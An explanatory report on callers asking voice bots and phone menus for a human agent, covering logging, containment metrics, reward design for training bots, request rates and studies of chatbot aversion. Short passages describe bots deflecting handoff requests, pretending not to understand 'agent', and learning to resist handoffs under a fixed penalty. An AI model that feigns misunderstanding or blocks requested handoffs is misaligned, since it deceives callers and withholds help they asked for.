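# Caller requests for a human agent as a training signal for voice bots

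## What happens when a caller presses 0 or says "agent"?

When a customer phones a company, a machine often answers first. Older systems use interactive voice response (IVR), a phone menu that callers work with keypresses or short spoken commands. Newer ones use a voice bot, which holds a spoken conversation using a script or a language model. Callers can ask for a person by pressing 0 (or star or hash on some systems), which is called a zero-out, or by saying something like "agent" or "let me talk to someone". If the company grants the request, it transfers the call to a member of staff, which is called a handoff.

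Companies have a machine answer calls first largely to save money. Rob McDougall, who runs the contact-centre software firm Upstream Works, told the trade publication CX Dive that staff account for about 70% of a call centre's costs. McKinsey's *Getting the best customer service from your IVR* describes a North American financial institution whose IVR each year fulfils more than ten million requests, about half its call volume, and saves it around $100 million. Each caller who asks for a person and gets one slightly reduces that saving, so companies count these requests, and some use the counts to tune or train their systems.

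### One call, step by step

OpenAI's prompting guide for its gpt-realtime voice model includes a sample script for the kind of line a customer might call about an internet bill. The bot greets the caller, asks the reason for the call, and asks one question to find out whether the problem is the bill or the connection. It then takes an email address or phone number to find the account, looks for the cause, and applies a credit or books a technician. It ends the call when the caller needs nothing else. An interactive voice response (IVR) system handles similar tasks with menus.

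The customer in this example hears the greeting and says "agent". Callers do this often enough that it has worried designers for decades. Kim wrote in *Online Call Quality Monitoring for Automating Agent-Based Call Centers* (2007) that many callers to speech-driven IVRs asked for a representative from the start, even when the system could easily have served them.

How the system recognises the request depends on its design. A keypress is simple to recognise because the phone sends a tone, though the menu may not have a branch for 0. A speech-driven IVR has to sort the caller's response into a fixed list of meanings, each with a confidence score. The system Kim studied, a customer-service line in the mailing business, had 38 meanings, including "NoMatch" for speech recognised with too little confidence and "TimeOut" for silence.

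*VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) describes two main designs for voice bots. A cascade chains three models: one transcribes the caller's speech, a language model decides what to do and say, and a third speaks the reply. A speech-to-speech system centres on a single model that takes in and produces audio. In a cascade, the request arrives as text, so a designer can match it against a list of keywords or pass it to a classifier. OpenAI trained gpt-realtime to use a function named escalate_to_human. According to its description, the model should call the function when a customer asks for someone else or expresses dissatisfaction with the call. An angry caller can therefore trigger it without asking for a person.

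The company running the bot decides what it does next. *AI Knowledge & Logic*, documentation from the support-bot vendor Octocom, says that how strongly a bot resists escalation is a business decision. The simplest response is to transfer the call. OpenAI's sample rules have the bot do this without further troubleshooting when a caller explicitly asks for a human, or after three consecutive turns in which it heard nothing or could not match what it heard. The voice product described in Salesforce's *The Art of the Handoff* also transfers immediately by default, but the page shows companies how to delay the transfer until the caller has given an email address or the bot has opened a support case. Octocom's mildest setting has the bot find out what the customer needs and take an email address before transferring the call.

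A bot can also respond by offering to help ("I can look at that bill for you now") or by saying that it didn't understand, which is sometimes true. Under a newer OpenAI voice guide, the bot should ask the caller to repeat unclear speech and not use the same clarification twice. But a bot that recognised "agent" can also claim not to have understood, and the caller can't tell the difference.

A deflection is any reply that keeps the caller with the bot after a request for a person, whether it is a single question about the reason for the call or a much longer delay. McDougall described calling an airline where pressing zero and saying "agent" both failed, and he went through five or six submenus before he reached anyone. He called such obstacles speed bumps and said they keep about 15% of incoming calls from reaching staff. This is one executive's estimate for IVRs, not a measurement of newer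 voice bots.

If the handoff goes ahead, the caller usually waits in a queue. Decagon, another vendor, distinguishes a warm transfer, where the employee first receives a summary of the conversation, from a cold one, where the employee gets no context and the caller has to start again. Some callers abandon the call, meaning they hang up before a person answers or before anyone has solved the problem. This can happen in the queue or at any earlier point with the bot.

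### What the log keeps

Kim's system logged each prompt, the transcription of each answer, the meaning the recogniser assigned to it and the confidence score. It stopped logging when the call was transferred or the caller hung up. Some current products also stop logging at transfer, including Velaro's bot under one of its transfer methods. The part of the call in which an employee finds out what the customer wanted may be recorded in a different system or not recorded at all.

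The software uses these events to assign each conversation an outcome. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents*, which covers bots in general and not just phone lines, classifies sessions as resolved, escalated or abandoned. A session can count as resolved because the user confirmed it, or only because the user stopped responding with no task left open. Escalated sessions are grouped by whether a business rule required the transfer, the bot failed too many times, or the user asked. Microsoft counts a session as escalated even if the user never reaches a person. Zendesk has a stricter measure that doesn't count a conversation as handled by the bot after any attempt at escalation, even a failed one.

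The measure managers see most often is containment, the share of calls that end without a human agent taking part, whether or not the bot solved the problem. Meyer and colleagues count only calls that the system resolves without a handoff, so a customer who gives up partway through the menus raises containment under the broader definition but not under theirs. McKinsey reports that many organisations track containment but never measure whether callers were satisfied with the IVR.

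One partial remedy is to track repeat contact, meaning a new call or chat about the same problem within a set period. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) measured repeat contact within 48 hours for a text-chat bot that answers questions about a company's referral programme. They tracked it separately from the share of conversations closed without a human, because a closed conversation does not always mean a resolved problem. In a randomised test against the company's older scripted bot, the new bot raised the closed share from 63.3% to 80.8%, while repeat contact fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. The fall makes it less likely that the new bot closed more conversations simply by keeping customers from reaching a human, though many customers still came back within two days.

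### How a logged event becomes a reward

A reward is a number computed from what happened in a conversation, which training then tries to raise. The plainest example from the phone world predates language-model bots. Suendermann and Pieraccini (2012), in *One Year of Contender*, described a method for tuning automated lines, most of their examples being technical support for cable television and internet. Where designers were unsure which of several prompts or procedures worked best, they built them all and let a randomiser send each call down one of them. The application logged the route, the length of the call and whether it had ended as an automated call. An analysis program then scored each alternative with

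R = T_A × A − T

where A is the automation rate, T is the average length of a call, and T_A is a trade-off factor that depends on staff pay and on hosting and telephone costs.

In an invented example, T_A is 10 minutes and two versions of the line handle requests for a person differently. The first transfers callers as soon as they ask, automates 20% of calls and averages 3 minutes, so it scores 10 × 0.20 − 3 = −1. The second asks the reason for the call first, automates 26% and averages 3.4 minutes, so it scores −0.8. The program gradually sends more calls to the second version because it scores higher, but keeps a small share on the first in case conditions change. In practice, 233 experiments of this kind handled 39 million calls, and the ten best added about 100,000 automated calls a month. Suendermann and Pieraccini defined automation as satisfying the caller's reason for calling, but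 the program read it from a category in the log, so the reward could be no more accurate than that category.

Contender chose among alternatives that people had written. Reinforcement learning changes the bot's own behaviour without anyone having to write a rule for it. According to *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025), the bot learns by trial and error to repeat actions that earned a high reward and avoid those that earned a low one.

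In *SpeechGym*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a voice bot this way, with a second model playing the caller. A call scored 1 if it met every condition of its task, such as leaving the right entries in the database, and 0 otherwise. Most calls failed at first, and a bot can't learn from a batch of identical zeros, so Fan and colleagues added 0.1 for each successful use of a tool and subtracted 0.1 for each failed one. The bot attempted every task four times. If the four attempts score 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10, their average is 0.125, and training makes the choices in the first and third attempts more likely and those in the other two less likely. On a separate voice benchmark, the trained bot's success rate rose from 24% to 53%, and it needed fewer turns per conversation. These small credits and penalties were not for handoffs, but they changed how the bot behaved over a whole call,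 and a credit or penalty for handoffs would enter the same calculation.

Stoianov and colleagues trained a chat bot that could earn a reward for a handoff if the customer's latest message matched a list of phrases asking for a human operator. It could also earn one if the case required no look-up in the company's documents and none of the bot's sampled attempts had opened customer records. Any other handoff scored zero, and even an eligible handoff earned less if another attempt at the same conversation had produced a better-scoring written answer. So when a customer typed "operator" and the bot handed over, the automation rate fell, but the bot could still earn a reward. A bot trained with a fixed penalty for every handoff can instead learn to resist handing over.

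### Five possible meanings of the request

All of this treats the request as one kind of event, though callers make it for at least five different reasons.

The bot may have failed on this call. Kim describes a bank customer who asks to move $250. The system registers $215, misses the customer's correction, and asks again. Kim's customer then falls silent, but another might say "agent". We can call this person a failed caller, meaning someone who would have used the bot if it had understood them and been able to help. A request made right after the greeting is hard to explain this way, since the bot has had no chance to make a mistake.

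Callers may ask for an agent because of a failure on an earlier call. Kim observed that recognition errors make callers reluctant to use IVRs, and Decagon says that a high rate of explicit requests often means customers have learned from experience that the bot cannot help them. Neither reports a measurement of this effect. If they are right, some requests reflect the mistakes of an earlier bot, and the current one may be much better.

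Other callers prefer people and would ask for one even if the bot worked well. Kim lists not wanting to talk to a machine among the reasons for leaving automation. A caller who asks for a person on most calls, whatever the bot does, is a habitual escalator. A company that can link a customer's calls can see this habit in its records, but it cannot tell whether the customer prefers people, because someone the bot has failed five times in a row may also ask every time.

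A caller may also have nothing against machines but expect this one to waste time. McDougall presses zero because he knows what submenus are like, and McKinsey mentions consumer websites that advise callers to mumble, or to press nothing and wait. Callers who expect to end up with a member of staff anyway will see the bot as an extra step, and may skip even one that usually works.

Finally, the problem may need human authority. Microsoft's example is a customer who wants to send more than $25,000 to a third party, above the limit the business has set for its bot. In OpenAI's sample instructions, billing disputes over $50 go to a person. The chat bot that Stoianov and colleagues built could look up records but not change them, and requests that needed more authority went to staff. Better speech recognition would not remove these requests, because the company has reserved the decision for its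 employees.

One call can have several of these causes. For example, a customer disputing an $80 charge might say "agent" before the greeting has finished because the amount is over the bot's limit, the same company's bot wasted ten minutes of their time last month, and they expect another round of menus. The customer might well have asked for an agent even if one of these causes were missing. Kim warned that even a nearly complete list of reasons from one phone system might not fit another. Microsoft's scheme would mark this call "User requested", which records the request but none of the reasons for it.

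## How often do callers ask for a person, and when in the call?

In published logs, the share of calls in which callers ask for a person ranges from about 18% to 51%. Much of that variation comes from how each organisation set up its phone line and what it counted. The most detailed log is one of the oldest.

### An internal directory at Microsoft

For several years, Microsoft used a speech system called VoiceDialer to answer all its internal directory calls. VoiceDialer asked callers whom they wanted and tried to match the answer to one of more than 20,000 names. To work out when such a system should hand a call to a receptionist, Horvitz and Paek (2007), in *Complementary computing*, analysed about a year of its logs, roughly 60,000 sessions. The sessions ended in five ways (the shares add up to 101% because of rounding):

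- 45% succeeded: VoiceDialer recognised the name and connected the call.
- In 25%, the caller asked for an operator by pressing 0, # or *.
- In 13%, the caller hung up.
- In 12%, VoiceDialer reached its limit of mistakes and transferred the call to an operator.
- In 6%, VoiceDialer decided that the name was not in the directory and transferred the call to an operator.

Callers therefore asked for an operator about twice as often as the system gave up after repeated mistakes. Among callers who neither hung up nor asked for an operator, Horvitz and Paek put the success rate at 66%, but their rounded shares give about 71% (45 out of 63), a difference they don't explain. On either figure, around three in ten of these callers ended up with an operator anyway. Recognition also got worse when nobody tuned the system for a while and employees came and went, so some months were probably worse than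 the average.

A VoiceDialer call had at most four steps, and at each one the system processed something the caller had said. Horvitz and Paek had enough requests for a person at each of the first three steps to test a predictive model on ten different splits of the data. At the fourth step they had only 12 requests, along with 37 hang-ups. Fewer calls were still going by then, so the small number of requests doesn't mean that callers became more patient.

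The step counts may also leave out the earliest requests, because a caller who pressed 0 during the greeting hadn't yet said anything for the system to process. There seem to have been many such callers. In the full log, callers' own requests account for 58% of the sessions that went to an operator (25 of 43 percentage points). In two sets of test calls that Horvitz and Paek used for simulations, the share was only 12% to 14% (257 of 2,115 sessions and 303 of 2,217). If the test sets contained only callers who had spoken at least once, most of the people who pressed 0 did so before VoiceDialer could misrecognize anything they said. Horvitz and Paek don't draw this conclusion, and the test calls may have differed from the rest in other ways.

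VoiceDialer handled one short task for people inside one company, using speech recognition from the mid-2000s, so its 25% figure is a poor guide to how often a customer with a billing problem would ask a current voice bot for a person.

### Newer logs

CovBot, a German voice bot that answered common questions about COVID-19 for 20 local health authorities, produced a much larger log. It predates bots built on language models. It looked for keywords, fell back on an older kind of text classifier when that failed, and could handle only one question per call. *Prospective mixed-methods study evaluating the potential of a voicebot (CovBot)* (Voelskow, Meßner and colleagues, 2023) analysed nearly 1.2 million calls from February 2021 to February 2022. At the median authority, callers wanted to speak to staff in 51% of calls, and the figure ranged from 7% to 78% across authorities. Overall, 15%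 of callers hung up immediately.

The 51% probably includes many people who would have accepted an answer from the bot. CovBot offered to forward a call after failing twice to recognise the question, or when the caller wasn't satisfied with the answer. At the median authority, it failed to recognise the caller's concern in 31% of calls. The software may have handled someone who opened by asking for an employee as another caller with an unrecognised question. Voelskow and colleagues don't separate these cases or report when in the call each request came.

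Frontdesk, which sells AI phone agents, has published figures for August 10 to September 6, 2026. Its *A human request can still lead to a long AI exchange* covers 4,809 calls to property-management businesses in which the caller asked for a person and the system later logged a transfer. *The data behind The Call Report* (2026) puts the full property-management sample at 27,103 calls to 19 organisations. Frontdesk gives no overall request rate, but the 4,809 calls are about 18% of that sample. Unless the software often mistook other remarks for requests, the true rate should be higher, because the 4,809 calls exclude requests that didn't lead to a logged transfer.

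One large customer accounts for 40% of these calls. The same calculation gives a rate of about 21% for that customer and 16% for the others combined, so the rate varies even among similar businesses using the same vendor.

Frontdesk also counted the bot's turns between a caller's request for a person and the transfer. In 41.2% of the 4,809 calls, the bot took at most one more turn, and in 17.6% it took five or more. Without the largest customer, the share with five or more turns falls to about 12.1%. Some of these turns may have been necessary, for example to find out which property the caller meant. The count starts at the request, so it doesn't show whether callers asked straight away or after a long conversation.

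Decagon, the vendor mentioned earlier, uses the term "barge" for callers refusing to talk to the bot at all (Li, 2026). In *Agent, agent, agent*, Li describes a Decagon bot that took over billing disputes from an IVR at a global telecoms company. Designers shortened its answers, removed questions that didn't help the caller, and stopped it from repeating the same bill details. Li reports that barge fell by over 15%, but doesn't give the rate before or after the change, or say whether the drop is relative or in percentage points. Some of the conversations the designers reviewed ran past thirty turns, so the measure may also have included people who gave up on the bot later in the call.

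*Artificial Intelligence-Driven Call Center Operations in a High-Volume Neurology Practice* (Espinosa, Espinosa and Espinosa, 2026) studies a voice bot that answered every call to a US medical practice. Patients could ask for a person at any point, and the practice always honoured the request, but the study doesn't report how many patients asked. None of the newer sources reports how many callers asked on their first turn, so there is no figure from a current bot to compare with Kim's observation that many callers ask from the start.

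### What callers report in surveys

Surveys cover people's experience with many companies, but they rely on what people remember doing or expect to do. Their sponsors usually have a commercial interest in the answers.

Parloa sells automated customer service, including voice bots. For its *Consumer Patience Index 2026* (2026), the research firm Propeller Insights surveyed 1,001 US adults online in spring 2026. All had contacted a customer service department in the previous 12 months, and Parloa didn't weight the results. Propeller Insights asked how many times they would repeat information to a chatbot or IVR system before hanging up or demanding a person. Of the respondents, 10.8% wouldn't repeat anything. The index says another 60.1% would repeat information only once, while Parloa's press release, *1 in 3 Americans would rather switch brands* (2026), says at most twice.

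The two documents also differ on the survey's main finding about timing. According to the release, 55.5% of respondents would use an automated system for less than three minutes before asking for a human. According to the index, the same 55.5% would "disengage" within three minutes if the system wasn't resolving their issue, and 18.1% would do so in under a minute. Someone can disengage by hanging up, so the share who would ask for a person within three minutes may be lower than 55.5%.

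Parloa also asked about past behavior. In the release, 53.6% of respondents admitted getting around a chatbot or IVR to force a transfer. Of those, 43.9% had yelled "human" or "person" into the phone and 34.8% had repeatedly pressed zero and random digits, or about 24% and 19% of everyone surveyed. In the index, however, 61.2% had yelled at automation to reach a human faster, which is more than the share who admitted forcing a transfer by any method. The figures presumably come from differently worded questions.

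eGain's *State of IVR Customer Experience*, which is undated, reports even more frequent requests. eGain also sells customer service automation. It collected 500 responses from consumers who had contacted a business or government organisation in the past year, had called on a smartphone and had used an IVR. It reports that 60% tried to zero out "very often or often", and another 26% "somewhat often". The published summary gives the answer categories but not the exact question, and "often" could mean every call to one person and every third call to another.

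ServiceForge has the opposite interest, because it campaigns to keep people in customer service. For its *Keep Service Human* (2025), the polling firm OnePoll asked 6,000 people "Have you ever requested to speak to a real person" rather than an AI agent or chatbot, and 83% said they had. This is compatible with VoiceDialer's 25%. If someone has an independent 25% chance of asking for a person on each call, the chance that they have asked at least once after six calls is 1 − 0.75⁶, or about 82%.

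### Why the rates are hard to compare

Callers can ask for a person only if they know or guess how. J.D. Power's *IVR Best Practice* reports that 79% of customers of top-performing companies thought they could leave the IVR and go directly to a representative, compared with 42% at lower-performing companies. A company that hides the option may therefore record fewer requests and more abandoned calls, even if its callers are no happier with the machine.

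In an older survey about phone menus, Clutch found that when callers can't reach a human, 70% press zero and 65% say words like "agent". If the system ignores these attempts, they may not appear in a company's figures. KFF Health News reported that John McGing called the US Social Security Administration on behalf of his son and reached an AI bot that kept giving generic answers. He said pressing keys did nothing.

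At the other extreme, some menus offer a person as an ordinary choice. *Assessing the Usage and Usability of a Mental Health Advice Telephone Service* covers a Ugandan helpline whose IVR offered recorded information or a live agent. Callers chose the agent in 1,710 (60%) of the 2,863 calls in which they picked an option, and they were using the menu as intended rather than trying to escape it.

The Ugandan figure also depends on which calls are counted. Callers made no selection in another 2,257 calls, and including them lowers the share who chose an agent from 60% to 33%. For CovBot, leaving out people who hung up immediately raises the median from 51% to 61%. Frontdesk's *A call record isn't always a conversation* finds no recorded caller speech in 29.9% of 147,885 records across all the industries it serves. If that share also held for Frontdesk's property-management calls, the 18% calculated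 above would rise to about 25% of calls with recorded caller speech.

Request rates can also be wrong because an organisation has miscounted its calls. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2025) explains that the agency counted responses by its IVR instead of calls until April 2025. A call with several responses could therefore count more than once, which would make a request rate based on that total too low.

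Staffing may affect how often callers ask for a person, as well as whether they get through. The health authorities using CovBot could switch forwarding off, and 37% of attempts to forward a call failed. At the Social Security Administration, callers who stayed on hold until an employee answered, instead of choosing a callback, waited an average of 1 hour 40 minutes in January 2025. The average was 19 minutes that September, after about 1,000 field-office employees a day had begun helping with the phones. The agency tells callers the estimated wait if it is over five minutes. Some people who hear this will stay with the automated service, and others may ask for a person earlier on their next call to join the queue sooner. The Inspector General didn't measure either effect.

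How often callers ask for a person also depends on the mix of problems they call about. Staff at the German health authorities noticed that questions became more complex as the public learned more about COVID-19, so the same bot could have received more requests for a person later in the pandemic without getting worse. Request rates will differ even more between a directory service, a billing line and a mental health helpline.

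A rate per call gives extra weight to people who call often. Phone numbers with at least five calls in Frontdesk's four-week window accounted for 42.1% of its property-management calls. A small group of frequent callers who always ask for a person could noticeably raise the rate, even if most other callers were content to use the bot.

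## Do callers ask for a person because they dislike machines?

Some callers who prefer people may simply enjoy human contact. Others may distrust algorithms, because they expect a machine to do the job worse or because they forgive its mistakes less readily than a person's. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. Still others may not mind machines but dislike any first stage that may fail and pass them on to a second. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway call this gatekeeper aversion in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (2025). Their experiments suggest that it explains most of people's reluctance to use customer service chatbots. If so, many callers would be about as reluctant to start with a junior employee.

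Few people say they prefer live agents mainly for the human contact. In 2023, Kagan and colleagues asked 202 people which of four statements fitted them best. Just over half (54%) preferred live agents because agents can handle more complicated requests, and 17% preferred chatbots because they are faster to reach. Another 16% preferred live agents because they like interacting with a human, only slightly more than the 12% who preferred chatbots because they don't. However, the answers had no consequences for the respondents, and people don't always know why they choose as they do.

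### A bot that saves time on average

Suppose a bot takes 2 minutes and solves the caller's problem 60% of the time. If it fails, the caller needs another 5 minutes with a person, including any wait. Out of ten such calls, six take 2 minutes and four take 7, for an average of 4 minutes, compared with 5 minutes for going straight to a person.

If people who know these numbers still choose the person, they care about something other than average time. They may want to avoid the 40% chance of a 7-minute call, or they may dislike having to start again with someone else, so their choice doesn't show that they dislike machines.

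Real callers rarely know these numbers, and a caller who doubts the 60% success rate may choose a person just to save time. At a success rate of 40%, trying the bot first takes an average of 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 5 minutes, the same as going straight to a person. Kagan and colleagues asked 400 people about a recent customer service contact. Chatbots had resolved 34% of requests in the 2022 wave of the survey and 42% in the 2023 wave, compared with 79% and 87% for live agents. If a caller expects this bot to match those chatbots, the average time is 5.3 minutes at the lower rate and 4.9 at the higher one, so trying the bot would save almost no time.

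### The choice participants faced

An experiment can remove this doubt by telling people the odds. For their first experiment, Kagan and colleagues recruited 771 US adults through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research, and analysed the choices of the 597 who passed checks on comprehension and consistency. Each participant made 33 choices between two channels. In the direct channel, participants waited in line for a server who always resolved their request. In the two-stage channel, they reached a first server immediately, but that server could fail. If that happened, they waited in line for a second server, who always succeeded.

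The requests weren't real problems, and being served mostly meant watching a progress bar and pressing a key when prompted. But participants lost time if they chose the slower channel. At the end, the software picked three of the 33 choices at random, and participants had to sit through the channels they had chosen before they received a fixed payment.

The expected time in the two-stage channel was

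first stage + (1 − p) × (line + second stage)

where p is the first server's chance of success. In the short version of the experiment, the direct channel always took 40 seconds, half of it in line. If every stage of the other channel took 20 seconds and p was 0.5, that channel also averaged 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40 seconds.

Kagan and colleagues started from this tie and varied one number at a time, either the success rate (25% to 75%), the length of the first stage (10 to 30 seconds), or the wait in line after a failure (0 to 40 seconds). Each of these three sets had 11 choices, with the two-stage channel ranging from 10 seconds slower on average to 10 seconds faster. Other participants faced the same choices with all the times doubled. Someone who cared only about expected time would pick the two-stage channel 5.5 times out of 11, counting the tie as half.

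To find out why people avoided the two-stage channel, Kagan and colleagues tested versions of the choice that removed possible reasons. In the simplest version, the channels were unnamed and looked alike, and the two-stage channel always went through both stages, with the times adjusted to keep the averages the same. This left the extra stage as the only reason to avoid that channel. Another version restored the uncertainty about whether the first server would succeed. In the labelled version, participants also learned that they were choosing between a live agent and a chatbot.

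The table lists these versions and four from later experiments, all of which kept the labels. The last two used only the short times.

| Version | Participants | Choice of the two-stage channel |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, both stages certain | 207 | 4.47 times out of 11 (short) and 4.32 (long), against a prediction of 5.5 |
| No labels, first stage may fail | 183 | Lower than with certainty (p < 0.001) |
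| Labelled as live agent and chatbot | 207 | Compared with no labels: no clear change (short), lower (long, p = 0.046) |
| Chatbot always offers an answer, right or wrong | 213 | Compared with the labelled version: lower (short, p = 0.019), no clear change (long) |
| Average total times shown | 214 | Compared with the labelled version: no clear change (short), higher (long, p < 0.001) |
| Real person as the live agent | 91 | 7.0 percentage points lower than in the labelled version |
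| Holding a button for the live agent, pressing keys for the chatbot | 86 | 9.9 percentage points lower than in the labelled version |

### Most of the reluctance had nothing to do with bots

Even with no risk and no mention of a chatbot, participants chose the two-stage channel about a fifth less often than they would have if they cared only about time. Kagan and colleagues call this transfer aversion. (The preprint gives these averages as figures for the direct channel, which must be a slip, because it presents them as evidence that people avoided the two-stage channel.)

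Uncertainty had a larger effect. In Kagan and colleagues' regression, the odds that a participant chose the two-stage channel were about eight times as high when both stages were certain as when the first might fail. They attribute this difference to risk aversion, and they call the combination of risk aversion and transfer aversion "gatekeeper aversion".

When the two-stage channel was faster on average, the share of participants who chose it was 10 to 70 percentage points lower than predicted. Telling people that the first server was a chatbot accounted for at most about 10 of those points.

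The labels had a detectable effect when waits were long but not when they were short. Kagan and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion amplifies gatekeeper aversion when more is at stake, but the evidence is thin. The p-value of 0.046 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only evidence in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.09. The difference between the labels' effects with long and short waits is also small enough to be chance.

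Two preliminary tests varied only whether a live agent or a chatbot provided the service. In one, 113 people spent 20 seconds each with a chatbot and a live agent, then chose one for another 40 seconds. Fifty-six chose the live agent and 57 the chatbot. In the other, 100 people chose between two identical two-stage processes, one starting with a live agent and the other with a chatbot, and they split 49 to 51.

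These results count against a strong general dislike of machines, but the samples were too small to rule out a moderate one. In the first test, the true share preferring the live agent could be from about 40% to 59%. The "live agent" was also only a label and some pictures, so people who enjoy human contact had none to look forward to.

In a later experiment, two research assistants who didn't know the hypotheses played the live agent in a typed chat. They greeted participants, asked if they had any questions, and recorded an "issue type" before starting the progress bar. This lowered the share choosing the chatbot by 7 percentage points, even though the conversation was short and scripted. Kagan and colleagues interpret the drop as algorithm aversion, but it could equally be a preference for human contact, since the live agent became more human while the chatbot stayed the same.

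The 9.9-point drop in the version with the button is harder to interpret. Kagan and colleagues had participants hold down a button while the live agent served them, on the theory that continuous contact feels more human than a series of key presses. When they tested this on other people without labels, 31% said holding the button felt like dealing with a live agent, and 27% said the same of pressing keys. With labels, the figures were 50% and 16%. Some participants may have chosen the live agent because they found holding a button less trouble than watching for prompts.

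### What made people choose the bot more often

Participants chose the two-stage channel more often when the first server was faster or more likely to succeed, and when the line after a failure was shorter.

In one version, the choice screen showed the average total time for each channel, so participants didn't have to do calculations like 2 + 0.4 × 5. This raised the share choosing the chatbot by up to 20 percentage points when waits were long, but made no clear difference when they were short. Some of the apparent gatekeeper aversion may therefore have been difficulty with the arithmetic.

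By contrast, whether the chatbot admitted failure affected people's choices only when waits were short. In the standard labelled version, the chatbot told people when it couldn't resolve a request. Fewer people chose it when it always offered an answer, right or wrong. The difference was between 5 and 10 percentage points in the choices where the chatbot was faster on average.

Kagan and colleagues also recommend shortening the wait for a person for customers whom the chatbot has failed to help. They estimated the savings with a simulation in which these customers wait 10% less than those who go directly to a person. More customers then try the chatbot first, and in the most favourable cases staffing costs fall by 11.5% to 14.7%. Adding the displayed times and the honest chatbot raises the largest saving to 19.7%. No participant faced a system that worked this way, so the figures depend on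 how well the simulation predicts behaviour.

The abstract of the published version, *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, keeps the findings on gatekeeper and algorithm aversion but no longer mentions the displayed times or the honest chatbot. Instead, it describes how a company that doesn't anticipate these aversions can make poor decisions about technology and staffing.

### Separating taste from time in a model

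For the simulation, Kagan and colleagues estimated how unpleasant participants found each second of the process. The estimates were practically the same for a second with the chatbot (0.1709 units) and a second with the live agent (0.1705). Participants minded the time after a failure more. Each second of it counted 23% more than it would have in the direct channel, or 15% more when the screen displayed the average times.

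In the earlier example, a weight of 1.23 on the human stage raises the weighted time for trying the bot from 4 minutes to 2 + 0.4 × 1.23 × 5 ≈ 4.5, still less than the 5 minutes for going straight to a person. A caller would prefer the person only if they gave the time after a failure a weight of more than 1.5. The bot's advantage shrinks if most of the 5 minutes is spent in a queue, because participants found a second in line about 20% less unpleasant than a second with the chatbot or the agent. With that adjustment, the two options are about equal. These estimates come from waits of seconds, and callers may feel differently about minutes.

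Kagan and colleagues used the same weights for everyone. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2025), in *Customer Service Operations*, let customers differ. In their channel choice model, customer i places a value v_i^agent on service from a live agent and a separate value v_i^bot on service from a bot. In outline, the customer compares

U_i^agent = v_i^agent − expected cost of the agent's route

U_i^bot = v_i^bot − time with the bot − (1 − p) × cost of the handoff and the second stage

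and chooses the larger, or neither if an outside option is better still. An agent who can't solve the problem may also transfer the customer to an expert. If the agent is busy, the customer can leave or turn to the bot, so some people who wanted a person end up with the bot anyway.

In their numerical example, Dada and colleagues set the customer's inconvenience at 1 for each period with the agent or the bot. After a transfer, it rises to 1.25 per period if the transfer was warm and 2 if it was cold. They based the difference on a survey in which customers preferred warm transfers even when they had to wait longer. A bot in this model can make only cold transfers.

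Suppose an agent always solves the problem in 10 periods, while a bot takes 6 periods, succeeds 60% of the time, and otherwise hands over to an expert who takes 10. Both routes last 10 periods on average (6 + 0.4 × 10). But time after a cold transfer counts double, so the bot's route comes to 6 + 0.4 × 2 × 10 = 14 and the agent's to 10. A customer will choose the bot only if they value its service at least 4 points more than the agent's.

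Two customers in this example can ask for a person for different reasons. One values both kinds of service at 50 and chooses the agent only because the bot would probably hand them off. If the bot's success rate rose to 85%, its route would cost 9, and this customer would switch to it. Another values the agent at 80 and the bot at 40. This customer would ask for the agent even if the bot never failed, so a company's records would show them as a habitual escalator.

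The model can't show how many customers are of each kind, because Dada and colleagues assumed the valuations instead of measuring them. In their example, valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 100. If each customer's two valuations are independent, the 4-point penalty for the handoff would change the choice of only about 4% of customers, and almost all the rest would choose by taste. The experiments found the reverse. The model is meant to help a company plan its bot and its staffing together, given that customers will respond to both.

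### From seconds online to a phone call

The experiments differ from a phone call. Participants could save at most 20 seconds on average, and they had no bill to dispute or appointment to change. They also do online tasks for money, which may make them more patient with clicking through screens than most callers. Doubling the times lowered the share choosing the two-stage channel by 4.4 percentage points, so people with more at stake may be even more reluctant to choose it.

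Participants also chose in advance, knowing the odds. On most phone lines, the bot answers and callers can choose only by asking for a person. In Kagan and colleagues' survey, 73% of chatbot users in the first wave and 61% in the second said the company hadn't offered them a choice.

None of the experiments involved speech. In the 2023 wave, 98% of the people who described a chatbot had typed to it, while 68% of those who described a live agent had phoned. A phone caller can't skim a bot's answer the way a chat user can, and the bot may mishear what the caller says. The dislike of a first stage that may fail should carry over to the phone, but these studies didn't measure how strong it is there.

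The largest experiment with spoken conversations and real stakes is in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), which studied job interviews at a recruitment firm hiring for customer service jobs in the Philippines. The firm let one randomly selected group of applicants choose between a human recruiter and an AI voice agent, and 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI. The share was 82% among 9,659 people who applied remotely and 69% among 3,420 who applied in person.

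Convenience probably explains part of why applicants chose the AI interviewer. They could take the AI interview at any time, even straight after the invitation. If they didn't choose within a certain time, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked and asked them to decide. Some may also have chosen strategically. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes applicants as picking the interviewer they expect to look stronger with. Someone calling about a bill has no such reason to choose. The AI could also usually complete the interview alone, so choosing it involved little of the risk that puts people off a gatekeeper.

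A better measure of outright refusal comes from applicants the firm assigned to the AI without giving them a choice. About 5% of their interviews ended because the applicant wasn't willing to talk to an AI. Customers might refuse more often, since job applicants have a strong reason to put up with an interviewer they don't like.

Research on AI in general also finds a fairly small average aversion. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combines 440 results from experiments with 76,142 participants and finds that consumers respond 0.21 standard deviations less favourably to AI. The aversion has weakened over time, and for judgements of competence it has been close to zero in the most recent years. It is also smaller in more realistic studies, whereas Kagan and colleagues found more aversion when they added realism. But they did this mainly by bringing in an actual person, which may have made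 the human option more attractive without making the chatbot worse.

Attitudes vary widely around the average, depending on the task. MIT's *How we really judge AI* cites an influential 2015 paper that found people less forgiving of errors by AI than by humans, and a well-known 2019 paper that found they preferred advice from AI. A later review of 163 studies, summarised by MIT Sloan (2025), attributes such conflicts to how capable people think the AI is and how much they feel the task needs personal treatment. The same caller might therefore be happy to get an account balance from a bot but want a person for a disputed charge.

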